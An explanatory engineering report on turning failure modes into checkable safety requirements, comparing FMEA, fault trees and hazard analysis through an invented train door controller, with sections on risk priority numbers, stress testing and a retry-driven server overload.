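# Deriving safety requirements from failure modes, compared with hazard analysis and fault trees

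## What are failures, hazards and safety requirements, and how are they connected?

A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do, or must never do, to stay safe. Engineers write them for aircraft, reactors and trains, and the hard part is knowing which ones to write. One way to find them is to ask how a system could fail, and then state what must be true for that failure not to happen. Fault tree analysis and hazard analysis are two well-known alternatives. In fault tree analysis, engineers pick one unwanted event, such as the accidental launch of a missile, and work back to its causes. In hazard analysis, they start with the harm they want to avoid and ask which states of the system could lead to it. The methods overlap a good deal, and their users disagree on what the basic terms mean, so this section starts by defining them.

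The running example is an invented train door controller, and every figure given for it is also invented. The train has two speed sensors, A and B, and a lock that holds the doors shut. The controller releases the lock when it receives a request to open and both sensors read zero. The outcomes to avoid are a passenger falling out and a passenger being trapped on board.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the train |
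|---|---|---|
| Failure | A component or system stops doing what its job requires | Sensor A stops measuring speed |
| Failure mode | One particular way in which something fails | Sensor A reads zero while the train moves |
| Fault | The cause, known or presumed, of a wrong state inside the system | A broken wire in sensor A |
| Loss | An outcome that the people concerned want to avoid | A passenger falls out |
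| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable | The doors are unlocked while the train moves |
| Safety requirement | A checkable statement of what the system must do, or must never do, to stay safe | The controller must keep the doors locked above a stated speed |
| Protected property | A condition that must stay true for the system to be safe | Sensors A and B are independent, so that no single cause makes both read zero on a moving train |

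### Faults, failures and hazards

The word "fault" causes the most confusion. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) links faults, errors and failures in a chain. A fault causes an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and the error may lead to a failure that a user can notice. The broken wire is a dormant fault while the train stands at a platform, because zero is the correct reading. When the train pulls out, sensor A still reads zero, which is now an error. But sensor B reads 40 km/h, so the lock holds and the controller has not failed, even though sensor A has.

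Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, uses "fault" for any undesired state of a part or system, including one in which the part works properly but at the wrong time. His example is a bridge that opens because someone pushed the button by accident. He calls this a "command fault", which is a useful concept with an unfortunate name. From here on, this report uses "fault" to mean a cause, as in the table.

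An analysis also needs a definition of failure, because without one, two analysts looking at the same train may count different failures. A sensor that is wrong by 30 km/h has failed, but one that is wrong by 0.1 km/h probably has not. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a contractor must define failure in general statements, in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits. For sensor A, that might be a reading more than 2 km/h off for longer than one second.

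In their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a form of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) separate hazards from losses by what designers can control. People near a nuclear plant may die if it releases radioactive material and the wind blows towards the city. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, and perhaps not the city's location, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. Similarly, the train's designers can control the door lock but not whether someone is leaning on the door.

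Not every state that precedes a loss counts. An aircraft in flight can crash, but Leveson and Thomas do not accept "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, because flying is what the aircraft is for. They also rule out "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard, and any wording that contains "unsafe", since the point of the list is to spell out what unsafe means. By those rules the train doors have at least three hazards:

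- The doors are unlocked while the train is moving.
- The doors are unlocked while the train stands with no platform beside them.
- The doors stay locked when passengers have to get out.

### Failure without danger, and danger without failure

Suppose that sensor A sticks at 5 km/h. The controller never sees two zeros, so it keeps the doors shut at every station. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish reliability, the continuity of correct service, from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The stuck sensor makes the controller unreliable but does not reduce its safety as far as falling out is concerned, because nobody can fall through closed doors.

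Improving one can even worsen the other. If each sensor sticks above zero once in 10,000 hours on average, a train with one sensor has its doors jam from this cause about that often. With two sensors, either can jam the doors, so it happens about once in 5,000 hours. Sensor B guards against the opposite failure mode, a false zero on a moving train, which would be enough to release the lock on request if there were only one sensor. Adding it therefore makes a fall less likely but a jammed door more likely. Whether it is worth adding depends on how often a jammed door matters, as it would a great deal in a carriage filling with smoke.

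Something similar happened to a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012, in an accident that Leveson and Thomas describe. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the design blocks them until switches detect weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate, so the reversers stayed blocked although the aircraft was on the ground and needed them. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

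In the reverse case, the train stops at a red signal on a viaduct. A passenger requests to open the door, both sensors correctly read zero, and the lock releases. Every part has worked as designed, but the passenger could fall from the viaduct.

Leveson and Thomas give several real cases like this. The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to cut the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected but nobody put in the software requirements. The software was running earlier than it needed to, because its developers wanted to even out the load on the processor, and it shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. A milder case involved the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with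 its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. The cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived. Nobody was hurt, but the standstill still counts as a loss, because a loss can be anything that the people concerned find unacceptable.

Leveson and Thomas attribute the lander accident to flawed system engineering, not to a component failure. Avižienis and colleagues would allow the word "failure", because on their definition a service also fails when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe the job. Part of the dispute is therefore about vocabulary. An analyst going through the leg sensors one by one might also have written down "signals touchdown too early" and traced the effect to the engines. That approach is harder to apply to the ferry and the viaduct, since there is no misbehaving part to start from. Leveson and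 Thomas picked their cases to argue for STPA, so the cases establish that such accidents happen, but not what share of all accidents they make up.

### What makes a requirement usable

"The doors shall be safe" is not a usable requirement, because no test could show that a door violates it, and two engineers could disagree about whether a door meets it.

Leveson and Thomas offer a simple first step, which is to turn the hazard round. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a rule that aircraft must satisfy those standards. For the train, "the doors are unlocked while the train is moving" becomes "the doors must stay locked while the train is moving". This is already much better, but the person who has to build the controller will still have questions. Whose job is it, the controller's or the driver's? Does a crawl at 1 km/h count as moving? What if a sensor is broken? A version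 that answers them might read:

> While the train is moving at more than 3 km/h, the door controller shall keep every door locked, even if one speed sensor gives a false reading. To check this on a test rig, a tester holds the request to open on, forces each sensor in turn to read zero, and raises the other's reading from just above 3 km/h to 120 km/h. The lock must not release.

This wording states who must meet the requirement, under what conditions and within what limits, and how to check that it is met. The limit is 3 km/h because this train's sensors cannot distinguish slower movement from a standstill, so a door could still open at walking pace. Some readers will dislike that risk, and stating the limit lets them see it and object.

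Avižienis and colleagues hold that a specification must give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for stated classes of faults and a given environment of use. The clause about one false reading limits this requirement to faults that affect one sensor. It does not cover two false zeros at once, so the requirement is useful only if A and B do not fail together, which is the protected property. If both sensors draw power through one cable and read zero without it, a single break can allow a moving train to be unlocked on request, even though the controller passed its test on the rig. The property therefore needs its own requirement, for instance that A and B share no cable or power supply.

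Designers of real systems have missed this kind of dependence. Leveson and Thomas describe the aircraft battery malfunctions of 2013, where a control system was supposed to open valves to clear the battery's smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the control system, so the valves could not move and the smoke stayed.

Frequency is harder to specify. A requirement can say "never", but no test can demonstrate that, so engineers often write a rate instead, such as one wrongful unlocking in 100 million operating hours. A single train would take more than 11,000 years to run that long, so the evidence has to come largely from calculation, which is reliable only if its assumptions are. The manufacturer of the aircraft batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

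Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a solution in early requirements. "The train shall have two speed sensors" rules out a third sensor, or one that measures speed in another way, before anyone has compared the options. Once the designers have chosen two sensors, detailed requirements must mention them, as the one about separate cables does. Leveson and Thomas also recommend that some requirements cover the case where the hazard occurs anyway. If a door unlocks on a moving train, the train must detect it, and something must happen to keep passengers from falling.

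### Three places to start

Engineers can derive safety requirements from three starting points. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with a part and ask what follows if it fails. For example, if sensor A reads zero on a moving train, they ask what happens to the controller and then to the passengers. In a fault tree, they start with one event, such as a door unlocking at 80 km/h, and ask which combinations of causes would produce it. In hazard analysis, as the term is used here, they start with a loss, such as a passenger falling out, then work out the hazards and how the system could get into those hazardous states. Hazard analysis can begin before anyone has decided to use sensors.

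FMEA is the oldest of the techniques for tracing the effects of failures that Dussault (1983) surveyed for the US Air Force in *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses*. After the Second World War, technology advanced faster than the reliability of the products built with it, so engineers began listing each failure mode and its effect on worksheets, which took a standard form in the 1950s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates FMEA to 1949 but notes that authors disagree about the year and the organisation where it began. Some credit Ford with inventing the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then.

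According to Ericson, H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile for the Air Force. Boeing then applied them to the whole missile, and the first technical papers on fault trees appeared at a conference in Seattle in 1965. Boeing, which was not a neutral judge, later credited fault trees with helping designers eliminate or control many hazards before accidents occurred.

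Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for NASA's Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis, and it relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

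Hazard analysis is harder to date because the name covers several techniques. Dussault describes three, including preliminary hazard analysis and fault hazard analysis. Engineers carry out the first while a design is still a concept, starting by reviewing the hazards of similar systems. The second came out of the Minuteman III programme; it closely resembles FMEA and also starts from hardware failures. STPA is much newer. It is based on an accident model from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, which draws on the systems theory that engineers first used for missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s.

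Each starting point restricts what an analyst is likely to see. Dussault notes that the FMEA worksheet covers failures one at a time, so an analyst can miss a pair of sensors that fail together. Ericson warns that a fault tree models only what contributes to the event at the top, which somebody has to choose first. A tree for "a door unlocks while the train is moving" will contain nothing about the train standing on the viaduct, however carefully the analyst draws it.

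## How does a list of failure modes become a list of requirements?

FMEA seems the easiest method to start with, since every system has a list of parts. AIAG (2019), an association of car makers and suppliers, calls it the most commonly used risk analysis method in the car industry. FMEA produces a table of things that might go wrong, which someone must turn into requirements before engineers can use it to build, for example, a door controller. The published procedures explain this step much less fully than they explain how to fill in the table.

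### Filling in the worksheet

Versions of FMEA divide much the same work into different numbers of steps. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) used five steps to study a collision avoidance system for cars, while the Department of Defense's 1980 procedure has eight.

Analysts begin by dividing the system into parts and drawing how the parts connect. The door system consists of sensors A and B, the controller, the lock, the request button, the cables between them, and their power supplies. Sensor A itself contains parts, such as a pickup that counts the teeth of a turning wheel, and the analysts decide whether to give those separate rows. If nobody has chosen the hardware yet, they can list functions instead, such as "measure speed", and work down to the parts later.

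Next they state what each part is for and list the ways it could fail to do that. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist to help them be more specific than "it breaks". It covers parts that operate too early, don't operate when they should, work intermittently, don't stop when they should, lose their output, or give a degraded one, as well as failures particular to the system. For the door lock, not stopping when it should means staying released after the train has started, which is easy to forget when thinking of locks that jam.

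For every failure mode, the analysts trace the effects upwards: on the part itself, on the next level up, and on the whole system. The levels join up, because an effect at one level is a failure mode at the next, as Sulaman and colleagues explain. A broken wire is a failure mode of the cable. Its effect is that sensor A reads zero, and that is a failure mode of the sensor. The analysts also look for causes, note how anyone would notice the failure, and record whatever already compensates for it. A completed row might look like this:

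| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Row number | A-03 |
| Part and function | Sensor A reports the train's speed to the controller |
| Failure mode | Reads zero while the train moves |
| Possible causes | Broken wire; corroded connector; wheel locked by hard braking |
| Effect on the sensor | Output is zero at any speed |
| Effect on the controller | Only sensor B now keeps the lock from releasing |
| Effect on the train | None at first; if B also reads zero, a request unlocks the doors at speed |
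| How anyone would notice | Nobody would |
| What compensates | Sensor B |
| Severity | Catastrophic |

A false zero from sensor A has no effect on the train while sensor B works, but analysts cannot mark the row as harmless on that basis. Under the Department of Defense procedure, they treat each failure as the only one in the system unless nobody can detect it. In that case, they must add a second failure and check whether the two together could be catastrophic or critical. A could stay broken for months because the current controller checks only whether both readings are zero, and the driver's display takes its speed from B. The analysts therefore add a false zero from B, and find that a passenger who presses the button at 40 km/h can open the door.

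Severity depends on the worst potential consequence. The Department of Defense has four categories: catastrophic (death, or loss of the whole weapon system), critical (severe injury or major damage), marginal (minor injury or damage) and minor (at most an unscheduled repair). Analysts then rank the rows, and the team decides what to do about each. The team must carry out every recommended action or document why it didn't.

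### What had to be true?

A worksheet usually has room for a recommended action, and for row A-03 an engineer might write "compare A with B". This is sensible but not yet a requirement, because it does not specify how large a difference matters, how long the difference must last, or what the controller should do about it.

There is little guidance on this step. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, requires engineers to derive safety requirements from top-level safety goals. Sexton, Priore and Botham (2014), in *Effective Functional Safety Concept Generation in the Context of ISO 26262*, complained that the standard only noted that safety analysis might help, without explaining how. They say that doing this step poorly can lead to over-engineered systems, late rework when missing requirements turn up, disagreements among suppliers about who is responsible for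 which safety mechanism, and, worst of all, an unsafe product. Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA also stops short of requirements because it leaves out the step in which analysts specify countermeasures, a reasonable omission in a comparison of how two methods find hazards.

One way to bridge the gap is to imagine that the failure has happened and nobody got hurt, and then ask what had to be true. For row A-03, sensor B had to be reading correctly when A went wrong, and it had to go on doing so until someone repaired A. This gives two protected properties:

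- No single cause makes both sensors read zero on a moving train.
- A false zero from one sensor does not stay hidden long enough for the other to fail as well.

The first is the independence of A and B, which already has a requirement for separate cables and power supplies. The second is new, and the analysts derived it from the row only because they asked what would happen if nobody noticed the failure.

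Writing down the property before choosing a fix is useful because there may be several ways to protect it, and the first that comes to mind is not always the best. One property may also cover several rows. For example, the row for a false zero from sensor B leads to the same pair, so a single requirement can deal with both rows.

### Five responses

Once engineers have written down the property, they can respond to the failure mode in five ways, and each leads to a different form of requirement.

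| Response | Form of the requirement | Example for row A-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the failure mode | A ban on some state or design feature | The controller must never treat a missing signal as zero speed |
| Make it rarer | A maximum rate under stated conditions | Each sensor may give a false zero at most once in 1 million operating hours |
| Detect it | A condition, a time limit and a reaction | If A and B disagree for a stated time, the controller must alert the driver |
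| Tolerate it | A function that must continue despite a named failure | The controller must keep the doors locked if either sensor reads falsely |
| Limit the damage | What must happen once the hazard exists | If a door unlocks on a moving train, its motor must hold it shut and an alarm must sound |

The Department of Defense gives first priority to eliminating catastrophic and critical failure modes, but a design change often removes only some of a failure mode's causes. Suppose that a new type of sensor sends a steady pulse even when the train stands still. A missing pulse then indicates a fault, so a broken wire can no longer be mistaken for zero speed. A wheel that locks under hard braking can still make a moving train appear to be stopped, because the sensor correctly signals that the wheel has stopped.

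A maximum rate is easy to write but hard to demonstrate, as with the limit of one wrongful unlocking in 100 million hours. It is also easy to confuse with an estimate. Lindsay, McDermid and Tombs (2000), in *Deriving Quantified Safety Requirements in Complex Systems*, found confusion in practice about whether engineers were using hazard analysis techniques to assess risk or to assign targets. For example, the present sensor's rate of about one false zero in 50,000 hours is an assessment, while a limit of one in 1 million hours is a target that the sensor would miss by a factor of 20.

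Detecting a failure helps only if a person or system responds, so the requirement has to include the response. If the driver is the one responding, the Department of Defense procedure calls for analysts to consider what happens if the driver responds wrongly. For example, a driver who sees an alarm that only flashes "DOOR FAULT" might stop at once, possibly in a tunnel.

Tolerating a failure normally requires a spare, which helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the original part. Limiting the damage, unlike the other approaches, does not depend on the analysts having found the right cause. For example, a motor that holds the door shut works just as well if the lock released because of a software bug missing from the list of failure modes.

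Other lists of responses exist. ECSS (2017), the standards body of the European space industry, groups methods for software under fault prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. The Software Engineering Institute (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University sorts design tactics for robust software into those that detect faults, recover from them and prevent them. Forecasting gives no requirement by itself, though it helps engineers choose realistic rates. Which list engineers use probably matters less than going through all of it, because those who like redundancy may otherwise choose it for every failure mode.

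### Working through one row

The train's designers keep both sensors and choose detection for row A-03. They first draft this requirement: if A and B disagree by more than 2 km/h for 200 milliseconds (ms), the doors stay locked and the controller alerts the driver. They then need to justify both the speed difference and the duration.

Each healthy sensor on this train is accurate to within 0.5 km/h, so two healthy sensors can differ by up to 1 km/h. A threshold below that would produce false alarms. The doors must be locked above 3 km/h, and at that speed sensor B may read as little as 2.5 km/h. If sensor A reads zero, the difference is 2.5 km/h, which the check must detect. Any threshold between 1 and 2.5 km/h would work, and 2 km/h leaves some margin on both sides.

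The time limit also has a lower and an upper bound. When the train pulls away, one sensor may register movement up to 150 ms before the other, so a shorter limit would set off the alarm at every station. (A train moving at about 3 km/h might still set it off, and trials would have to show how often.) For the upper bound, the designers can use the car industry's fault tolerant time interval. AIAG (2020), a list of corrections to the industry's FMEA handbook, defines this as the minimum time for which a system can misbehave before a hazardous event occurs, if no safety mechanism steps in. The handbook's first printing had "maximum" instead of "minimum", and a designer who planned for the slowest case could build a check that was too slow for the fastest.

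In the fastest case on the train, B fails immediately after A while a passenger is pressing the button. The lock's bolt takes 500 ms to withdraw, so the interval is 500 ms. The check takes 200 ms to produce a result and 100 ms to act on it, which is fast enough. Under AIAG's rule, monitoring that takes longer than the interval gets the worst possible rating, the same as no monitoring.

There is still a serious mistake in the first attempt. While A reads zero and B reads 40 km/h, the doors would stay locked anyway. The dangerous moment comes when B drops to zero too. At that point the sensors agree again, the condition "A and B disagree" is no longer true, and the lock can release. As worded, the rule about the doors adds nothing, and all the benefit comes from the alert. The controller has to remember the disagreement:

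> If the readings of sensors A and B differ by more than 2 km/h for 200 ms, the door controller shall, within a further 100 ms, alert the driver and keep every door locked. It shall keep them locked until a member of staff resets the check, even if the readings agree again.

The test follows from the wording of the requirement. On the rig, a tester keeps the open request active, sets both sensors to 40 km/h and forces A's reading to zero. The alert must appear within 300 ms. The tester then forces B's reading to zero as well, and the lock must not release. A controller built to the first attempt at the requirement would fail at this point. The tester repeats these steps with A and B swapped, and checks that a 1 km/h difference between the sensors lasting a minute, or a 10 km/h difference lasting 150 ms, triggers nothing.

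The check misses failures in which both sensors drop to zero within 200 ms of each other, because the disagreement doesn't last long enough to count. This hardly matters for independent failures, because with one false zero per sensor in 50,000 hours, the chance that B fails in the same 200 ms as A is about one in a billion. But the check always misses a single cause that affects both sensors at once, such as hard braking that locks both wheels. The new requirement protects the second property and relies on the first.

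The check also creates a new danger, because a broken sensor can now keep passengers locked inside a stopped train, and hazard analysis has to address that. The car industry's handbook has a place for recording such changes. According to Ansys, which sells FMEA software, the handbook separates the effect of a failure without adequate diagnostics from the milder effect that remains after the system responds. For row A-03, the entry without the check is "doors can unlock at speed", and the entry with it is "doors stay locked at the next station".

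Finally, the designers record where the requirement came from. The Department of Defense gives every row an identification number for this purpose. If the new requirement is D-17 and its test is T-17, the designers link A-03 to D-17 and D-17 to T-17, in both directions. Recording these links is dull work, but they help when someone wants to change something. Suppose that two years later drivers complain about false alarms, and a manager suggests raising 200 ms to one second. The 200 ms would look arbitrary on its own, but an engineer can follow the links to the original row, find the 500 ms bolt, and explain why one second is too long. If the railway replaces the sensors with a type that cannot give a false zero, the same links show which requirement it may be able to drop.

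A failure that has no row in the worksheet can also lead to a new requirement. Lutz and Mikulski (2003) used anomaly reports from seven spacecraft to study critical, unanticipated changes to requirements. Some requirements therefore came to light only after something had behaved unexpectedly. The worksheet will not contain them if nobody reopens it after the design review.

### Deciding which rows come first

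A real worksheet can have hundreds of rows, and a team cannot work on all of them at once. The variant called FMECA, in which the C stands for criticality, adds a ranking. If failure rates are available, the Department of Defense procedure gives each failure mode a criticality number:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the failure rate of the part, α is the share of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time, and β is the probability that the failure mode, if it occurs, leads to the loss. Suppose that sensor A fails 125 times in a million hours and 16 per cent of those failures are false zeros, or 20 in a million hours. Service lasts 10 hours a day, so t is 10. To find β, assume that a false zero stays hidden until the next inspection, 1,000 hours later. The chance that B also gives a false zero in that time is 20 per million hours times 1,000 hours, or 2 per cent. If someone falls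 out in half of those cases, β is 0.01 and C is 2 in a million per day.

If we add the alert, and it only gets the train out of service within an hour, the time in which B can fail shrinks from 1,000 hours to one, so β and C both fall by a factor of 1,000. This reduction is a fairly strong argument for detection, and it doesn't require better sensors.

The weak point is β, which the procedure describes as the analyst's judgement, and the "half of those cases" above is a guess. The calculation also relies on the same protected property as the check, which is that A and B fail independently. If one cause always made both fail, the 2 per cent would become 100 per cent and the criticality number would be 50 times higher.

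Teams without failure rates can sort the failure modes into five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". With or without failure rates, teams plot probability against severity and give priority to the failure modes that are both likely and severe.

Car makers, and later hospitals, used a simpler formula, the risk priority number. A team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where 10 means hardest to detect, and multiplies the three scores. Sulaman and colleagues, who used five-point scales, describe a detectability scale on which 5 means that existing controls will very probably catch the cause. Multiplying by that score would move well-guarded failures up the list, though the description may only be a mistake in the write-up.

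The larger problem is that very different failures get the same number. On the train, a false zero might score 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detectability. A door chime that often fails to sound might score 3, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores multiply to 108, although the false zero could kill a passenger and the silent chime is a nuisance.

Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out his objections in detail:

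- Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, for example, and the value just below 1,000 is 900.
- Many combinations share a value. There are 24 ways to get 60, and as many to get 72 or 120.
- Small changes have uneven effects. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216.
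- Comparing two numbers makes little sense without some measure of how much a point of severity is worth in points of occurrence or detectability.

A more basic problem is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

The method fails as a measure of risk because the scores are not quantities and a low severity can cancel out against a high occurrence. The other objections are less serious. The gaps would be harmless if the rows were in the right order, and the uneven effects would be correct if the scores measured real quantities, because making an accident worse matters more when the accident is common. Users had partly noticed the method's failure. Quality Digest (2020) points out that the older practice already required attention to any failure mode with a severity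 of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. That rule would have covered the false zero, but not a failure with a severity of 8.

Several researchers have tried to repair the formula. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) compares the simpler proposals, using a train's air conditioning as the test case. One proposal is to add the scores instead of multiplying them. The 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes this method for scores on a logarithmic scale, where each point stands for multiplication by a fixed factor, so adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The sum runs from 3 to 30 without gaps, and it separates the false zero (17) from the chime (15). But it has more ties than the product, with up to 75 combinations of scores giving the same sum. Exponential formulas have far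 fewer ties, but their scale is enormous and barely readable. Ciani and colleagues conclude that no formula fixes every defect without introducing others.

Car parts suppliers that sold to both European and North American manufacturers had been scoring failures on two different sets of tables, one from AIAG and one from its German counterpart, the VDA. In 2019 the two associations published a joint handbook with a seven-step procedure. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists among the main changes that an "action priority" replaces the risk priority number. In their slides on the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) objected that the risk priority number gives each factor equal weight and does not distinguish between the different combinations of factors that produce a score of 80.

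Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but instead of multiplying the scores, they look up the combination in a table and read off high, medium or low. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection, according to Quality Digest. The consultancy ComplianceXL says, roughly, that a high rating calls for action, a medium rating calls for action or a documented reason why the present controls are adequate, and a low rating leaves the choice to the company. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, has since introduced the method too.

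The handbook also deals with an ambiguity in the word "detection". Bowles describes the old score as the likelihood of detecting a failure in later tests, before the product reaches a customer. The check on sensors A and B instead detects a failure while the train is running. For this the handbook has a supplementary analysis of monitoring and system response, with its own scores and table. One of AIAG's corrections concerns an entry in that table, which gives an effect with a severity of 9 a low priority if its cause is very rare and the monitoring is reliable. So a deadly failure mode can still end up at the bottom of the list if the team has good evidence for the other two scores.

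That proviso is the weak point, because the table removes the meaningless multiplication but not the guesswork in the scores. When Shebl and colleagues compared the scores of two hospital teams with the hospitals' incident reports, they found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. Staff do not report everything, so the teams may have been closer to the truth than this suggests, but the mismatch is still a concern. The teams also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most. The action priority is best used to decide which rows to work on first, since it cannot show that a low-priority row needs no requirement. On a system as small as the train doors, a team can work through every row.

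### One failure at a time

Dussault noted the main limit of FMEA, which is that each row describes a single failure. The Department of Defense rule about undetectable failures partly compensates for this, and without that rule row A-03 would have looked harmless. The procedure also requires analysts to identify combinations of failures that could be catastrophic or critical, but a worksheet gives them no good way to find these. A system with 100 failure modes has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. Nobody would fill in that many rows, and almost all of them would be pointless.

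The usual response is to combine FMEA with fault trees, which Sulaman and colleagues recommend as a complement. The ECSS handbook covers both methods for software. FMEA supplies the failure modes, and often their rates, while the fault tree shows which combinations matter, so analysts don't have to check every pair. Building the tree may also reveal a failure mode missing from the FMEA worksheet, which analysts then need to add.

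## What does putting a system under pressure reveal about what must be protected?

Worksheets and fault trees contain only the failures that somebody thought of. Engineers can also worsen the working conditions of the system, or a model of it, until something fails. This can reveal failures that no worksheet contained, and they can derive a requirement from such a failure with a fairly short argument.

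Designers write down only some of the assumptions their designs depend on. The designers of the train doors assumed that the sensors would stay above a certain temperature, that the power supply would hold its voltage, and that staff would repair a sensor after an alert. On an ordinary day, all of these assumptions hold with some margin, so nobody finds out which has the smallest. Pressure is anything that pushes a system towards the limit of what its designers planned for, such as load, damage, attack or incentives. As a pressure rises, the assumption with the smallest margin against it fails first. If the system then stops doing its job, it depended on that assumption, which becomes a protected property when stated as a condition.

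In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen saw a similar need to state the preconditions of safe operation more explicitly and communicate them better to the people who run the plant.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a pressure, and a function that the system must keep performing.
2. Raise the pressure until the system loses that function.
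3. Record what failed first, and at what level.
4. Remove the pressure and record whether the system recovers by itself.
5. Name the assumption that turned out to be false.
6. Write a requirement that keeps it true, with a margin beyond the worst pressure expected in service.

The first part to fail hides whatever would have failed next, so engineers repair it and run the test again. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, recommends continuing to watch after a failure as the load returns to normal, to see whether the component recovers without human help and how far the load must drop first. It also recommends testing both a gradual rise in load and a sudden jump, because the two can give different results.

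### Cold sensors

Electronics makers test products under physical stress with highly accelerated life testing (HALT). Engineers put a product in a chamber, step the temperature down and up, and then add vibration, going well past the conditions it will meet in service. They look for the operating limit, where the product stops working but recovers when the stress eases, and the destruct limit, where it stays broken.

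Suppose engineers cool one of the train's speed sensors in this way. At −31 °C its reading drops to zero although the test wheel is still turning, and the sensor works again when the chamber warms up. The coldest night on record along the line was −28 °C. The worksheet row for a false zero did not list cold as a possible cause. Because A and B are the same model, one very cold night could make both read zero. The check that compares them would help only if they failed more than 200 ms apart.

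The sensors' independence therefore depended on an assumption about the weather. A requirement might read: "Each sensor shall measure speed correctly down to −40 °C, and below that it shall report a fault instead of zero." The first half gives a margin of 12 degrees, and the second covers the case where that margin is too small.

Despite its name, highly accelerated life testing (HALT) does not measure how long a product will last, because the stress in the chamber is unlike years of ordinary use. Engineers also have to judge which failures matter. For example, a sensor cracking at −90 °C is probably irrelevant to its use on a railway.

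### Broken parts and the code that handles them

Fault injection means damaging or disabling a part on purpose and watching what the rest of the system does. The tester who forces sensor A to read zero on the rig is injecting a fault. Chaos engineering applies the idea to large computer systems, often while customers are using them. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* suggests shutting down a primary server, or using firewall rules to simulate a network outage across a region. Engineers gradually make the failures worse while running load tests. According to O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering*, companies in finance, e-commerce and aviation use the method.

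Designers of large services expect parts to break, but the code they write to handle this is often the weak point. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data on many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or their data. In 92% of these 48, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other 150 failures.

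In one case, the code for handling a rare error consisted of a log message and a comment that read "TODO", and the error took down a cluster of 4,000 computers. Trivial mistakes like this accounted for 35% of the catastrophic failures. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the problem.

The developers had tested these programs thoroughly, including with randomly injected errors. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures needed more than one event to trigger them, and in most of those the order of events also mattered, so random tests could easily miss them. They recommend working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to construct a test that reaches it. These tests can be small, since three computers were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures.

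The property to protect here is that an error one part can survive does not bring down the rest. One resulting requirement is that tests must run every line of error-handling code before release. On the train, the code that responds when A and B disagree may run once in several years, so ordinary service would hardly ever reveal a mistake in it.

The 92% does not show how often programmers get error handling wrong, because the sample contains only failures. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it excludes the many errors that software handled correctly. All five programs also manage data across many computers, so the share could be quite different in a door controller, for example. The contrast between 92% and 25% is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same programs.

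### A server that cannot recover

Overload is the easiest pressure to quantify. An imaginary server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Each client, such as a phone app, gives up on a request after two seconds and tries again, up to four attempts in all. Requests wait in a queue with room for 5,000, and the server takes them in order of arrival.

Now the server freezes for ten seconds. Every attempt fails, so the clients try each request four times, demand rises from 800 to 3,200 attempts a second, and the queue fills up. When the server starts working again, a request that gets into the queue waits five seconds behind about 5,000 others, and by then the client has given up. The server is running at full capacity, but all its answers arrive too late, so every request still fails and the clients still make 3,200 attempts a second. The service will stay down until somebody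 intervenes, even though the server is no longer frozen.

The designers had assumed that demand would stay near 800 requests a second. The condition to protect is that fresh requests plus retries stay below capacity. With 800 fresh requests a second, the system has room for 200 retries, so retries may be at most 25% of fresh requests.

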